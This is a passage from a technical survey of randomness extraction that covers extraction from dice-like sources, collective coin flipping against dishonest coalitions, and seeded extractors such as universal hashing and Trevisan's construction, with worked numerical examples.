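Kamp and colleagues describe how the impossibility results led researchers to concentrate on simulating randomized algorithms and then, in the 1990s, on seeded extractors. Researchers later returned to fixed functions for narrower classes of sources, such as those whose generator has little memory. The theorem covers only functions of the bits alone, so it does not rule out protocols that use the bits to choose measurements on quantum devices.

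### Sources with more than two symbols

Sources over larger alphabets are a partial exception. Beigi and colleagues replace the adversary's two coins with a fixed set of dice. The dice have the same faces but different probabilities, and the adversary chooses which die to roll each time after seeing the earlier results. The user knows the set of dice but not which one the adversary picks.

A fixed function can extract almost fair bits if each face can be given a numerical score so that, for every die, the average score is zero and the variance is positive. Extraction is impossible if the only scores that average to zero for every die are all zero. When every face has positive probability on every die, one of these two conditions always holds.

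Each die gives one linear equation for the scores. Five six-sided dice give five equations in six unknowns, which always have a non-zero solution, so extraction is possible for any five dice with all probabilities positive. Six such dice generally leave only the zero solution. So do two different coins, because their two equations determine both scores, and this is why extraction fails for ordinary Santha–Vazirani sources. Grouping their bits into longer symbols doesn't help, because any function of the groups is still a function of the bits.

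Consider two three-sided dice with probabilities (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.25, 0.35). No face has the same probability on both. But if the faces score 2, 1 and −3, the average is 0.4 + 0.5 − 0.9 = 0 for one die and 0.8 + 0.25 − 1.05 = 0 for the other. The extractor then works as follows:

1. Start with a total of 0 and add the score of each roll.
2. Stop when the total reaches at least M or at most −M, for some threshold M chosen beforehand.
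3. Output 1 if the total is positive and 0 if it is negative.

The adversary can't change the average of the total, because every die has an average score of zero. Because the variance is positive, the total eventually reaches a threshold. It can overshoot by less than 3, so the average of zero makes the two outputs nearly equally likely. With M = 300, each output has a probability between 300/603 and 303/603, or 49.75% to 50.25%. The smaller of the two variances is 4, so the average number of rolls is at most 303²/4, about 23,000. An institution with a deadline must also set a maximum number of rolls, which adds a small error.

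The same method works for two coins if the user has a reliable record of which coin the adversary tossed each time. For the coin that shows heads 60% of the time, heads scores 2 and tails −3. For the 40% coin, heads scores 3 and tails −2. Both averages are zero, so extraction is possible again. Two users who want to compute the same bit without communicating must both have that record. Beigi and colleagues give an example in which Alice sees every toss and every choice of coin, while Bob sees every toss but misses 1% of the choices. They can't agree on an almost fair bit, because the tosses are the only information both are certain to have.

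The two conditions leave a gap when some faces have probability zero on some dice. *Complete Classification of Generalized Santha-Vazirani Sources* (Beigi, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2017) closed this gap. One example has three dice and four faces, with probabilities (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1/3, 2/3) and (0, 0, 2/3, 1/3). Scores of −1, 1, 0 and 0 for the four faces average to zero on every die. But the adversary can ignore the first die and use the other two as biased coins, which makes the source an ordinary Santha–Vazirani source.

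Extraction is therefore possible exactly when every subset of the dice has scores that average to zero for each die in the subset and are not all zero on the faces those dice can show. The scores may differ from subset to subset. If a single set of scores averages to zero and has positive variance on every die, the error can fall exponentially with the number of rolls. Otherwise it falls only as a power of that number.

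The exponential rate requires a different extractor from the one with thresholds. It scales the scores to lie between −1 and 1 and keeps a running value Z, which starts at 0. Each roll adds half its score, multiplied by 1 − |Z|, to Z, so the steps shrink as Z approaches −1 or 1. The average of Z stays at zero whichever dice the adversary picks, but Z soon settles near −1 or 1. The output is the sign of Z after a fixed number of rolls.

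All of these extractors require accurate knowledge of the dice, whereas von Neumann's method works without knowing the coin's bias. If the die assumed to have probabilities (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) really has probabilities (0.202, 0.5, 0.298), its average score is 0.01 instead of zero. If the adversary always rolls this die, the threshold extractor with M = 300 outputs 1 about 82% of the time. A lower threshold reduces the effect of this drift but makes the overshoot matter more. With M = 30, the drift alone makes the extractor output 1 about 54% of the time. Even if the dice have exactly the assumed probabilities, the extractor is only guaranteed to output 1 between 47.6% and 52.4% of the time.

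## 1985 to 1993: Coalitions that choose their bits after seeing the others

A Santha–Vazirani adversary can bias every bit a little but controls none of them completely. When several parties pool their random bits, often most of the bits are fair but a few dishonest parties control theirs completely. Ben-Or and Linial (1985), in *Collective Coin Flipping, Robust Voting Schemes and Minima of Banzhaf Values*, asked how n parties can still produce a nearly fair coin toss. In the simplest version, each party announces one bit, and a function chosen beforehand turns the n bits into a result of 0 or 1. The honest parties toss fair coins, and the dishonest ones form a coalition that sees the honest bits before choosing its own.

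XOR gives no protection when a participant can choose its bits after seeing everyone else's. If the ten institutions announce their seeds one after another, the last can choose a seed that makes the option it wants win.

### Influence, and the majority vote

The influence of a coalition is the probability that the result is still undetermined after the honest parties have tossed their coins. Dodis (2006) shows how influence relates to bias in the survey *Fault-Tolerant Leader Election and Collective Coin-Flipping in the Full Information Model*. Suppose the honest bits force a 0 with probability q0, force a 1 with probability q1 and leave the result undetermined with probability q. The coalition can get a 1 with probability q1 + q or a 0 with probability q0 + q. If the function is fair when everyone is honest, the gains over 1/2 in the two directions add up to q. For a single party both gains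 are q/2, but a larger coalition may have most of its influence in one direction.

In a majority vote, a coalition can change the result only when the honest votes are nearly tied. With 10,001 parties, the result is 1 if at least 5,001 bits are 1, so a coalition of 10 decides the result when between 4,991 and 5,000 of the 9,991 honest bits are 1. The number of 1s among the honest bits has an average of 4,995.5 and a standard deviation of about 50, so each of these ten values has a probability of about 0.8%. The coalition's influence is therefore about 8%, and it gets the result it wants with probability 54%.

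The table also covers a lottery in which each party announces four bits and a majority vote decides each bit of the selection seed.

| Coalition among 10,001 parties | Influence on one vote | Gets the bit it wants | Its favoured option of 16 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 50.4% | 6.5% |
| 10 | 8.0% | 54.0% | 8.5% |
| 100 | 68.5% | 84% | 50% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |

A coalition of b parties has an influence of about 0.8 × b/√n when b is well below √n. When b reaches √n, which here is 100 parties or 1% of the total, the coalition can make its favoured option win half the time.

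### Iterated majority and tribes

Ben-Or and Linial found functions that resist coalitions better than majority. In one of them, n = 3^h parties take majority votes in groups of three, the results of three groups go into another majority vote, and so on for h stages. A party can change its group's result only if the other two disagree, which has probability 1/2, and the same holds for a group's result at every later stage. Each party's influence is therefore 2^−h, or about n^−0.63.

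If the results of three groups are open with probabilities p1, p2 and p3, the vote among them is open with probability (p1 + p2 + p3 − p1 × p2 × p3)/2. By induction, a coalition's influence is at most the sum of its members' influences. With eight stages and 6,561 parties, ten parties have influence at most 10/256, or 3.9%, which is half their influence in the majority vote among 10,001 parties. However, 2^8 = 256 well-placed parties control the result completely, because they can win two of the three votes at every stage.

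The tribes function splits the parties into blocks, called tribes, and outputs 1 if all members of at least one tribe announce a 1. For 709 tribes of ten parties each, the probability of a 0 is (1 − 2^−10)^709, almost exactly 1/2. A party can change the output only if the other nine members of its tribe all announce a 1 and no other tribe is unanimous for 1. The probability of this is about 0.1%, whereas the probability that a single party decides a majority vote of this size is about 0.95%. But a coalition of ten parties that makes up a whole tribe can force a 1 every time.

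### The theorem of Kahn, Kalai and Linial

With tribes, every party has an influence of order (log n)/n, according to Cherniavsky and Rudra's notes on a lecture by Linial, *More on the influence of variables on boolean functions* (2005). Kahn, Kalai and Linial proved in *The Influence of Variables on Boolean Functions* (1988) that no fair function can improve on this by more than a constant factor. In every function of n bits with two equally likely results, some party has an influence of at least c × (log n)/n, where the constant c does not depend on the function.

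The proof again uses Fourier analysis. If the function's results are −1 and +1, the squared weights of the XORs in its Fourier sum add up to 1, and a party's influence is the sum of the squared weights of all XORs that contain its bit. Friedgut writes in *KKL's influence on me* that the step that shaped later research was the use of a hypercontractive inequality due to Bonami, Beckner and Gross. Roughly, it implies that a party with little influence contributes very little to XORs of few bits. In one version, if a party has influence I and we divide the squared weight of each XOR that contains its bit by 3^s, where s is the number of bits in that XOR, the results add up to at most I^1.5.

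For example, suppose that each of a million parties had an influence below 3 in a million:

1. The influences would add up to less than 3. This sum counts the squared weight of each XOR once for every bit in it, so XORs of six or more bits would hold less than half of the total squared weight.
2. A fair function gives no weight to the empty XOR, so XORs of one to five bits would hold more than half.
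3. Add up the left side of the inequality over all parties. An XOR of s bits counts s times, with a factor of 1/3^s each time, and s/3^s is at least 5/243 for s up to 5. The total would exceed 0.5 × 5/243, or about 0.010.
4. The right side would add up to at most 1,000,000 × 0.000003^1.5, or about 0.005, which contradicts step 3.

So some party must have an influence of at least 3 in a million. Step 1 alone would give only 1 in a million, because the influences of a fair function add up to at least 1. As n grows, the argument still works for XORs of up to a constant times log n bits, which is where the factor log n comes from. In tribes, each of a million parties has an influence of about 10 in a million.

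A coalition can then recruit members one at a time. It picks the most influential party, fixes that party's bit at the value that favours the desired result, and treats what remains as a new function. Ben-Or and Linial had shown that it is enough to consider monotone functions, in which changing a bit from 0 to 1 never changes the result from 1 to 0, so one fixed value is always the better choice. Each recruit multiplies the probability of the unwanted result by at most 1 − c × (log n)/n, for some constant c. Starting from 1/2, about 3.9 × n/(c log n) recruits reduce that probability to 1%. So every fair one-round function of single bits has a coalition of order n/log n that almost always gets the result it wants, and the coalition's share of all parties shrinks toward zero as n grows.

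This assumes that the honest bits are fair. *Biasing Boolean Functions and Collective Coin-Flipping Protocols over Arbitrary Product Distributions* (Filmus and colleagues, 2019) allows each honest bit to have its own bias. Some coalition of size on the order of n × (log log n)/log n can still force one of the two results, so biased coins do not help much.

### The Ajtai–Linial function

Miklós Ajtai and Nathan Linial came close to this limit in *The influence of large coalitions* (1993). They proved that some functions resist every coalition up to order n/(log n)^2. Their construction, which Dodis outlines, combines many functions similar to tribes:

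1. Split the n parties at random into blocks of about log n − 2 log log n parties, and draw a random target bit for each party.
2. Call this split satisfied if, in at least one block, every party announces its target bit.
3. Repeat step 1 to get n independent splits, each with its own targets.
4. Output 1 if all n splits are satisfied.

Each split fails with probability about 0.69/n, so all n succeed about half the time. A split remains open to a coalition of b parties only if two events both occur. First, no block without coalition members matches its targets, which has probability at most about 1/n. Second, in some block with coalition members, all the honest parties match theirs, which has probability of order b(log n)^2/n in a typical split. These events concern different blocks and are independent, so their probabilities multiply. Summing over the n splits gives a total influence of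 order b(log n)^2/n.

A coalition can fill a block in one split, but its members are scattered across blocks in most of the others. The hard part of the proof is showing that this holds for every coalition at once.

The table compares the functions, using base-2 logarithms. The last column omits constant factors, so it shows only how the expressions scale.

| Function | Resists coalitions up to order | For a million parties |
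|---|---|---|
| XOR | none | 0 |
| Tribes | less than log n | 20 |
| Majority | √n | 1,000 |
| Iterated majority of three | n^0.63 | 6,100 |
| Ajtai–Linial | n/(log n)^2 | 2,500 |
| Limit for any function (Kahn, Kalai and Linial) | n/log n | 50,000 |

If constants are ignored, the Ajtai–Linial expression overtakes iterated majority only at about 40 million parties, so it offers no advantage for a lottery with a few thousand participants. The gap between n/(log n)^2 and n/log n is still open for single-bit messages.

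### Explicit functions and longer messages

Ajtai and Linial drew their splits at random and proved that suitable ones exist, but gave no efficient way to compute a function guaranteed to work. In *Explicit resilient functions matching Ajtai-Linial* (2015), Meka constructed one, a monotone function with three layers of AND and OR gates. Such functions have since become a component of two-source extractors. *Improved Bounds for Coin Flipping, Leader Election, and Random Selection* (Chattopadhyay, Ringach and colleagues, 2025) uses an explicit function from 2024 whose output is within order b(log n)^2/n + n^−0.99 of uniform when b of the n parties are dishonest.

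They also built a one-round function that outputs m nearly uniform bits, for any m of at least (log n)^2. Half of the parties feed their bits into a variant of the Ajtai–Linial function, which outputs a block number. The other half are divided into blocks of m parties, and the bits of the chosen block are the output. With b dishonest parties, at most b of the n/(2m) blocks contain one, so the chosen block is probably honest if b is well below n/m. Chattopadhyay and colleagues proved that no one-round function that takes one bit from each party and outputs m bits can resist coalitions of a larger order than n/m. With m = (log n)^2, this is the same order that the Ajtai–Linial function resists when it outputs a single bit. A lottery that needs a four-bit selection seed could therefore use the first four of the m bits and resist coalitions of the same order as if it needed only one.

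The limits on a coalition's power are more complicated when parties send longer messages. Suppose each of n parties announces a number from 0 to n − 1, and the result is 1 if nobody announces 0. If all parties are honest, the result is 1 with probability about 1/e, or 37%. Any single party can make the result 0 by announcing 0, but a small coalition can hardly raise the chance of a 1, because every honest party must still avoid 0. The recruiting argument fails here because a party's influence may all be toward 0 when the coalition wants a 1.

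In 2004 Ehud Friedgut conjectured that a small coalition can still always force one of the two results. *A Resolution of Friedgut's Conjecture on Influential Coalitions* (Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani, 2026) proves this for coalitions of order n/√(log n), whatever the length of the messages. The proof builds a coalition by adding parties who can push the result towards 0. If the parties with enough influence in that direction run out before a 0 is nearly certain, a theorem by Hamed Hatami shows that another coalition, of at most √n parties, can force a 1. One-round protocols therefore cannot resist coalitions of a fixed percentage of the parties, however small that percentage is.

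### Several rounds and the lightest bin

Protocols with several rounds can resist such coalitions. In *Coin-flipping games immune against linear-sized coalitions* (1993), Alon and Naor proved that in some protocols, a coalition made up of a share c of the parties can influence the result with probability at most a constant times c.

No protocol can withstand every coalition of half the parties. Michael Saks proved this by splitting the parties into two halves, one that wants a 0 and one that wants a 1. Suppose the parties speak one at a time, which only makes a protocol more resistant, and work backwards from the end. Once everyone has spoken, one half has its result. Before each earlier message, the speaker's half can win if some message leads to a position it can win. Otherwise, every message leads to a position the other half can win. So one of the halves can force its result from the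 start.

Uriel Feige's lightest-bin protocol of 1999 works against any fixed share of dishonest parties below one half. Leaving aside small details about uneven numbers, it elects a leader as follows:

1. Each party announces a random bit, which puts it in bin 0 or bin 1.
2. The parties in the bin with fewer members stay, and the others drop out.
3. The remaining parties repeat steps 1 and 2 until only one is left. This is the leader.
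4. The leader tosses the coin or draws the selection seed.

Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 parties are dishonest, and the 8,000 honest parties split almost evenly between the two bins, say 3,955 and 4,045. The dishonest coalition sees this split before choosing its bins, and it wants as many members as possible to survive. But the lighter bin can hold at most 5,000 parties, so at most 1,045 dishonest parties can join the 3,955 honest ones, which raises their share only from 20% to 20.9%. If more joined, that bin would become the heavier one and everyone in it would drop out.

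The protection weakens as the number of parties falls. With 70 honest and 30 dishonest parties, an honest split of 31 to 39 is ordinary, and it allows 19 dishonest parties into a bin of 50, raising their share from 30% to 38% in one round. Feige's bound guarantees an honest leader with a positive probability that doesn't shrink as n grows, but that probability may be far from 1. If the leader of a 16-option lottery is dishonest with probability 20%, the coalition's favoured option wins with probability 0.2 + 0.8/16, or 25%.

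With two bins, the protocol takes about log n rounds. More bins make it faster, but each bin needs enough honest parties to keep the honest counts nearly equal across bins. If the 10,000 parties used 100 bins, the bins would average 80 honest parties, but the emptiest would have only about 60. The coalition could add almost 40 members to that bin and nearly double its share in one round. With a suitable number of bins in each round, the protocol takes about log* n rounds, where log* n is the number of times one must take the logarithm to get from n to 1 or less. For a million parties, log* n is 5.

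Chattopadhyay and colleagues showed that this is close to optimal. If each of n parties sends one bit per round for k rounds, some coalition with on the order of n/log^(k) n members can get its result with probability 99%, where log^(k) is the logarithm applied k times. Such a protocol therefore needs at least log* n − O(1) rounds to resist coalitions containing a fixed share of the parties.

Extra rounds do not remove the coalition's advantage entirely. Dodis cites a theorem by Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Linial that applies to protocols with any number of rounds. If an option wins with probability p when everyone is honest, some coalition of b of the n parties can make it win with probability at least p^(1 − b/n). In a lottery over 16 equally likely options, some coalition of a tenth of the parties can thus raise a given option's chance from 6.25% to at least 8.2%, and some coalition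 of a quarter can raise it to at least 12.5%.

### What these protocols need from the channel

All these protocols assume a broadcast channel on which every party receives the same messages and knows who sent them. If a dishonest party could tell some parties it was in bin 0 and others it was in bin 1, the parties would disagree about who was still in the election. If it could send messages under false names, it could control a larger share of the parties.

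Within a round, the coalition may wait for all the honest messages before sending its own. But each round must end before the next begins, and nobody may change a message afterwards. Dodis also assumes that dishonest parties never break the rules detectably, for example by sending nothing. A real protocol would need a rule for missing messages, such as counting them as 0. The parties don't need private channels or cryptography, and the guarantees hold against a coalition with unlimited computing power.

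The coalition's power also depends on the order of the messages. If parties speak in a fixed order, a dishonest party sees only the messages sent before its own. In *Condensing and Extracting Against Online Adversaries*, Chattopadhyay, Ringach and colleagues (2024) measure such a party's power by its online influence.

Finally, the adversary must choose the members of the coalition before the protocol starts. An adversary who can corrupt parties during the protocol will wait for the election and then corrupt the leader. Majority voting still works against this adversary, because all parties have the same role and there is no better moment to corrupt one of them. It resists about √n corruptions, and Ben-Or and Linial conjectured that no protocol does better. Haitner and Karidi-Heller proved the conjecture up to logarithmic factors, for protocols with any number of rounds, in *A Tight Lower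 Bound on Adaptively Secure Full-Information Coin Flip* (2020).

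## From 1988: Extractors that use a short uniform seed

No fixed function can extract randomness from every source of high min-entropy, so an extractor for all such sources needs a random seed to choose the function.

For example, let the seed have as many bits as the source string, and let the output be the XOR of the source bits at the positions where the seed has a 1. Suppose the source is uniform on the 1,000-bit strings with an even number of ones, so the XOR of all the bits is always 0. The output is constant only if the seed is all zeros or all ones, which has probability 2^−999. For every other seed, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But a party who knows the seed beforehand can force the output to be 0 by supplying only strings whose selected bits XOR to 0.

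Noam Nisan and David Zuckerman turned the idea into a general definition in the 1990s. A (k, ε)-extractor takes an n-bit string from a source and a seed of s uniform bits that are independent of the string. It outputs m bits that are within statistical distance ε of uniform for every (n,k)-source. A function that ignores the source and outputs the seed meets this definition, so most applications require a strong extractor. In a strong extractor, the output and the seed together are within ε of uniform. The output then looks almost uniform even to someone who has read the seed, so the user can publish the seed.

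Being strong also means that an extractor's error, averaged over all its seeds, is at most ε, though a few seeds may give a larger error. With ε = 2^−40, at most one seed in a million gives an error above one in a million.

### The leftover hash lemma

The best-known strong extractors are universal hash functions. A family of functions with m-bit outputs is universal if, for any two different inputs, a function picked at random from the family gives both the same output with probability at most 2^−m. The leftover hash lemma states that such a family is a strong extractor, with the seed picking the function. Russell Impagliazzo, Leonid Levin and Michael Luby published the lemma in 1989, and Impagliazzo and Zuckerman named it, according to Smith's *Some Notes on Randomness Extraction* (2025).

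The proof uses the collision probability of a distribution, which is the chance that two independent draws from it are equal, or the sum of its squared probabilities. The steps below follow *Extractors and the Leftover Hash Lemma* (Reyzin, Steinke and Wilson, 2011). Let K = 2^k, M = 2^m and S = 2^s.

1. Whatever the first draw from the source is, the second equals it with probability at most 1/K. The source's collision probability is therefore at most 1/K.
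2. Now draw an extractor seed and a source string, twice, and compare the two pairs of seed and output. The seeds agree with probability 1/S. If they do, the outputs agree when the strings are equal, which has probability at most 1/K, or when different strings have the same hash, which has probability at most 1/M. The collision probability of the pair is thus at most (1/S) × (1/K + 1/M).
3. There are M × S possible pairs. The sum of the squared differences between their probabilities and the uniform 1/(MS) equals the collision probability minus 1/(MS). By step 2, this is at most 1/(SK).
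4. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of N absolute values is at most the square root of N times the sum of their squares. Here N is MS, so the absolute differences add up to at most √(M/K).
5. Statistical distance is half of that sum, so the error is at most ½ × 2^(−(k−m)/2).

Solving for m gives an output length of k − 2 log(1/ε) + 2 bits, with logarithms to base 2. The difference k − m is called the entropy loss. A lottery over 16 options needs m = 4 output bits. If the source has 16 bits of min-entropy, the error ε is 1/128, so no option wins with probability above about 7.03%.

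### A 256-bit key with 200 bits of min-entropy

Suppose two people share a uniform 256-bit key, and an eavesdropper has stored a 56-bit summary of it. The summary might be 56 of the key's bits, 56 XORs of them or anything else. Reyzin, Steinke and Wilson recall that a 56-bit summary reduces the key's min-entropy by at most 56 bits, meaning that the eavesdropper's best guess at the key is right with an average probability of at most 2^−200. They also show that the lemma holds for this average version of min-entropy. The two people can therefore treat the key as a source with n = 256 and k = 200. For an error of 2^−40, they can extract 200 − 80 + 2 = 122 bits.

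Toeplitz hashing is a convenient universal family for this. It multiplies the 256-bit string by a 122 × 256 matrix of bits, using XOR for addition, and all the bits along each diagonal of the matrix are equal. The first row and first column determine the whole matrix, so the extractor seed has 256 + 122 − 1 = 377 bits.

Two different strings have the same hash exactly when the matrix maps their XOR to all zeros. In the column matching the first 1 in the XOR, each row's entry is a seed bit that did not affect the result of any row above. Each row's result is therefore a fair bit independent of the results above it. All 122 results are zero with probability 2^−122, so the family is universal.

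The two people with the shared key have no private channel, so the eavesdropper sees any bits that one sends to the other. They therefore can't use 122 bits of the extractor seed directly as a secret key, even though the seed is three times as long as the output. But they can send all 377 bits of the seed in the open and still extract a secret 122-bit key from the key they share. Charles Bennett, Gilles Brassard and Jean-Marc Robert studied this task, called privacy amplification, in 1988.

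The user can also reuse the seed. Suppose a device produces 1,000 strings, each with at least 200 bits of min-entropy given the earlier ones, and the seed is independent of them all. One extractor seed yields 122,000 bits in total, with a total error of at most 1,000 × 2^−40, or about one in a billion. A single public lottery gets neither benefit. An institution that has 377 trusted uniform bits can use four of them directly as the selection seed.

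### A better bound for rare events

A small statistical distance is a weak guarantee when a lottery has very many options. For universal hashing there is a better one. Barak, Dodis and colleagues (2011), in *Leftover Hash Lemma, Revisited*, applied the Cauchy–Schwarz step only to the outputs that matter. If an event has probability p under uniform bits, its probability under the extracted bits is at most

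p + √(p × 2^(−(k−m))).

Suppose a lottery over 2^20 options hashes a source with 40 bits of min-entropy down to 20 bits. The general bound on the output's distance from uniform is about 0.0005, which would allow one option to win with about 500 times its fair probability. The bound of Barak and colleagues limits any option named before the draw to at most twice its fair probability.

They were interested in cryptographic keys. Suppose a forger breaks a signature scheme with probability 2^−80 when the key is uniform, and the user hashes 200 bits of min-entropy down to a 128-bit key. The general bound on the forger's success probability with the hashed key is about 2^−37, while the new bound is 2^−80 + 2^−76. Applications like this one need an entropy loss of only log(1/ε), half of what the lemma normally requires.

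### How short the extractor seed can be

Jaikumar Radhakrishnan and Amnon Ta-Shma proved in 2000 that every strong extractor that meets some mild conditions has

- an extractor seed of at least log(n−k) + 2 log(1/ε) − O(1) bits, and
- an output of at most k − 2 log(1/ε) + O(1) bits,

where O(1) stands for a constant. A randomly chosen function matches both limits up to the constants, but storing its table of values would take far too much space. An extractor that is not strong can also return the randomness of its seed, so its output limit is s bits higher.

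In the example with n = 256, k = 200 and ε = 2^−40, the upper limit on output length is about 120 bits plus a constant, so the Toeplitz hash's 122-bit output is essentially optimal. Its 377-bit seed is far longer than the lower limit of about 86 bits minus a constant.

The entropy loss comes from random fluctuations. Suppose an extractor spreads 2^k equally likely strings over 2^m outputs at random. Each output gets 2^(k−m) strings on average, and the actual number typically differs from this average by about its square root. The relative error is therefore about 2^(−(k−m)/2), and reducing it to ε requires an entropy loss, k−m, of about 2 log(1/ε).

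For the seed length, Trevisan and Roch sketch a proof of a slightly weaker bound:

1. Mark slightly more than a share ε of the outputs at random.
2. Call a source string a miss if no extractor seed takes it to a marked output. There can't be more than 2^k misses. Otherwise a source uniform on them would have enough min-entropy but would never produce a marked output, although uniform bits do so with probability above ε.
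3. A source string has at most 2^s outputs, one for each extractor seed, so it is a miss with probability of at least about (1−ε)^(2^s).
4. On average, there are thus at least about 2^n × (1−ε)^(2^s) misses. Since this is at most 2^k, the seed length s is at least log(n−k) + log(1/ε) − O(1).

In the example, this gives about 45 bits. Marking half of the outputs instead gives the full bound. The marked share of one string's 2^s outputs then varies around one half by about 2^(−s/2), and keeping this variation below ε requires 2 log(1/ε) bits.

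Universal hashing can't get close to these limits. Reyzin and colleagues give an example that multiplies the source string by the extractor seed in a finite field and cuts the result to m bits, which requires an n-bit seed. Barak and colleagues cite Douglas Stinson's result that even approximately universal families need at least the smaller of n − m and m + 2 log(1/ε) seed bits, minus a constant. That is about 134 bits here.

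Barak and colleagues show that it is not safe in general to publish a short seed and let everyone expand it to 377 bits with a pseudorandom generator. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, they construct a generator and a universal hash for which anyone who knows the short seed can tell the output from uniform almost every time. The method does work when the output has only a few bits, as in a lottery over 16 options. They also argue that it is probably safe with ordinary ciphers, because a failure would turn the cipher into a form of public-key encryption, which would be a major surprise.

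### Trevisan's construction

In 1999 Luca Trevisan obtained much shorter extractor seeds by adapting a pseudorandom generator that Nisan and Avi Wigderson had built for a purpose unrelated to weak sources. The generator stretches a short seed by evaluating a hard function at many related points. Its output looks random only if the function is hard to compute, which nobody can prove for a suitable function. Trevisan replaced the hard function with the source string. A string from a source with high min-entropy almost never has a short description, which is all the hardness the argument needs. According to *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023), the same reinterpretation works for every generator that uses its hard function only as a black box.

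The extractor has three steps:

1. Encode the source string with an error-correcting code as a much longer string of 2^t bits, so that t bits are the address of one position in it.
2. Choose m sets of t positions in the extractor seed beforehand, so that any two sets share only a few positions. Such a collection is a design.
3. For the i-th output bit, read the seed bits in the i-th set as an address, and output the bit of the encoded string at that address.

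Smith describes a simple design by Tzvika Hartman and Ran Raz. It arranges t² seed bits in a square grid, where t is prime. Each polynomial p over the numbers modulo t gives a set of bits, one from each column, with the bit in column x taken from row p(x). The sets from two different quadratic polynomials share at most two bits. With t = 151, the extractor seed has 22,801 bits, and the quadratic polynomials give about 3.4 million sets.

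Suppose a user wants 100,000 output bits from a million-bit source with 500,000 bits of min-entropy. The proof that this works assumes that the output is more than ε from uniform and derives a contradiction:

1. If the output is not close to uniform, then for some i there is a rule that predicts the i-th output bit from the earlier ones with probability of at least 1/2 + ε/m. Andrew Yao proved this general fact about tests and predictions.
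2. Fix the seed bits outside the i-th set at the values that suit the prediction rule best. The i-th address can still be any position in the encoded string. But each earlier output bit now depends on at most two seed bits, so a table with four entries describes it completely.
3. With these tables, the rule predicts slightly more than half of the encoded string correctly. The code is list-decodable, which means that only a short list of source strings have encodings that agree this well with any given prediction.
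4. The tables and a place on the list therefore identify the source string. The tables take at most 400,000 bits and the place on the list takes few, so the rule can succeed on only about 2^400,000 strings. A source with 500,000 bits of min-entropy almost never produces one of them, so the rule cannot exist.

The short seed thus yields more than four times as many nearly uniform bits. *Sumset Structure in Local Computation* (2026) gives the general seed length as order log²(n/ε)/log(k/m). This can be as low as order log n if the output is much shorter than the min-entropy, for example when k is √n, m is the fourth root of n and ε is 1/n. A version by Raz, Omer Reingold and Salil Vadhan extracts almost all of the min-entropy but needs a seed of order log²(n/ε) × log k.

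### Optimal seed length, and speed

In 2009, Venkatesan Guruswami, Christopher Umans and Vadhan gave an extractor whose seed length is optimal up to a constant factor. For any constant η above 0, it outputs (1−η)k bits using a seed of order log(n/ε) bits. It first applies a condenser, which raises the entropy rate, and then an extractor for sources of high entropy rate. One of their condensers reads the source string as a polynomial f over a finite field and its seed as an element y of the field. It outputs f(y), f(ζy), f(ζ²y) and so on, where ζ is a fixed element whose powers include every non-zero element.

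These constructions run in polynomial time, but that can be too slow in practice. In *Nearly-Linear Time Seeded Extractors with Short Seeds*, Dean Doron and João Ribeiro note that all earlier extractors with short seeds take at least on the order of n × log(1/ε) steps, and cryptography needs a very small ε. People who implement extractors therefore often choose universal hashing, which is fast but needs a long seed.

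Doron and Ribeiro's extractor has the same seed length and output length as that of Guruswami, Umans and Vadhan, but its running time is only n times a power of log n, however small the error. They also start with a condenser, after checking that two existing ones are fast enough. In one version, they then use part of the seed to sample blocks of decreasing length from the condensed string. Each block has high min-entropy even given all the longer ones. They use the rest of the seed to extract bits from the shortest block, then use those bits as the seed for extracting from the next block, and so on up to the longest.

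If the min-entropy or the error is very small, the user must first find certain prime numbers, and in some cases a suitable ζ, but only once for each choice of parameters. The theorem gives no values for its constants, and Doron and Ribeiro leave a practical implementation to future work. They also give a version of Trevisan's extractor that runs in linear time when the output is short enough. Trevisan's extractor is still of interest because it has the shortest seeds of any extractor known to be secure against an adversary with quantum information about the source.

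In this table, O hides constant factors.

| Strong extractor | Length of the extractor seed | Output length |
|---|---|---|
| Toeplitz hash | n + m − 1 | k − 2 log(1/ε) + 2 |
| Trevisan | O(log²(n/ε)/log(k/m)) | any m below k |
| Raz, Reingold and Vadhan | O(log²(n/ε) × log k) | k − 2 log(1/ε) − O(1) |
| Guruswami, Umans and Vadhan; Doron and Ribeiro | O(log(n/ε)) | (1−η)k |
| Limit for any extractor | log(n−k) + 2 log(1/ε) − O(1) | k − 2 log(1/ε) + O(1) |

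No known explicit construction combines a seed of optimal order, a very small error and an entropy loss that is a vanishing share of k. *Asymptotically Optimal Two Source Extractors for Arbitrary Constant Entropy Rate* (2026) therefore still uses two seeded extractors. One loses only about 2 log(1/ε) bits but has a longer seed, and the other has a seed of optimal order but outputs only half of the min-entropy.

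### Running a randomized algorithm without an extractor seed

A randomized algorithm that answers a yes-or-no question can run on a weak source alone. *Efficiently Extracting Randomness from Imperfect Stochastic Processes* (2012) describes how to do this by taking one string from the source, running the algorithm on the extractor's output for every possible seed, and returning the majority answer.

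Suppose the algorithm errs with probability at most 25% on uniform bits, and the extractor has an error of 10%. Call a source string bad if more than 35% of the extractor seeds lead to a wrong answer. There are at most 2^k bad strings, because otherwise a source uniform on them would have min-entropy of at least k, and the algorithm would err more than the 35% of the time that the extractor's guarantee allows. *Hardness of Range Avoidance and Proof Complexity Generators from Demi-Bits* (2025) states this counting argument for any test of the extractor's output. A source with min-entropy k + 40 therefore produces a bad string with probability at most 2^−40. On every other string, at least 65% of the seeds lead to the right answer, so the majority vote over all seeds is correct.

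With an s-bit seed, this method takes 2^s runs. A 20-bit seed takes about a million runs, but the Toeplitz hash's 377-bit seed would require 2^377, which is infeasible. If the seed length is of order log n, the number of runs is polynomial in n. Before such extractors were available, Zuckerman's simulation of algorithms that err in only one direction took n^(O(log n)) time, using R-bit strings whose min-entropy was a small power of R.

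A lottery can't use this method, because no option is the right answer. For almost every source string, the 2^s outputs contain each of the 16 options about equally often. A majority vote would pick whichever option is slightly more frequent, and the source may favour strings that make one particular option win. Any other rule for combining the outputs is also a fixed function of the source string, so some source of high min-entropy makes it pick the same option every time. The same applies to cryptographic keys. Trevisan (2006), in *Pseudorandomness and Combinatorial Constructions*, calls it ironic that seeded extractors do not satisfactorily solve the problem that led to their definition, generating high-quality random bits for cryptography.

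### Sources that depend on the extractor seed

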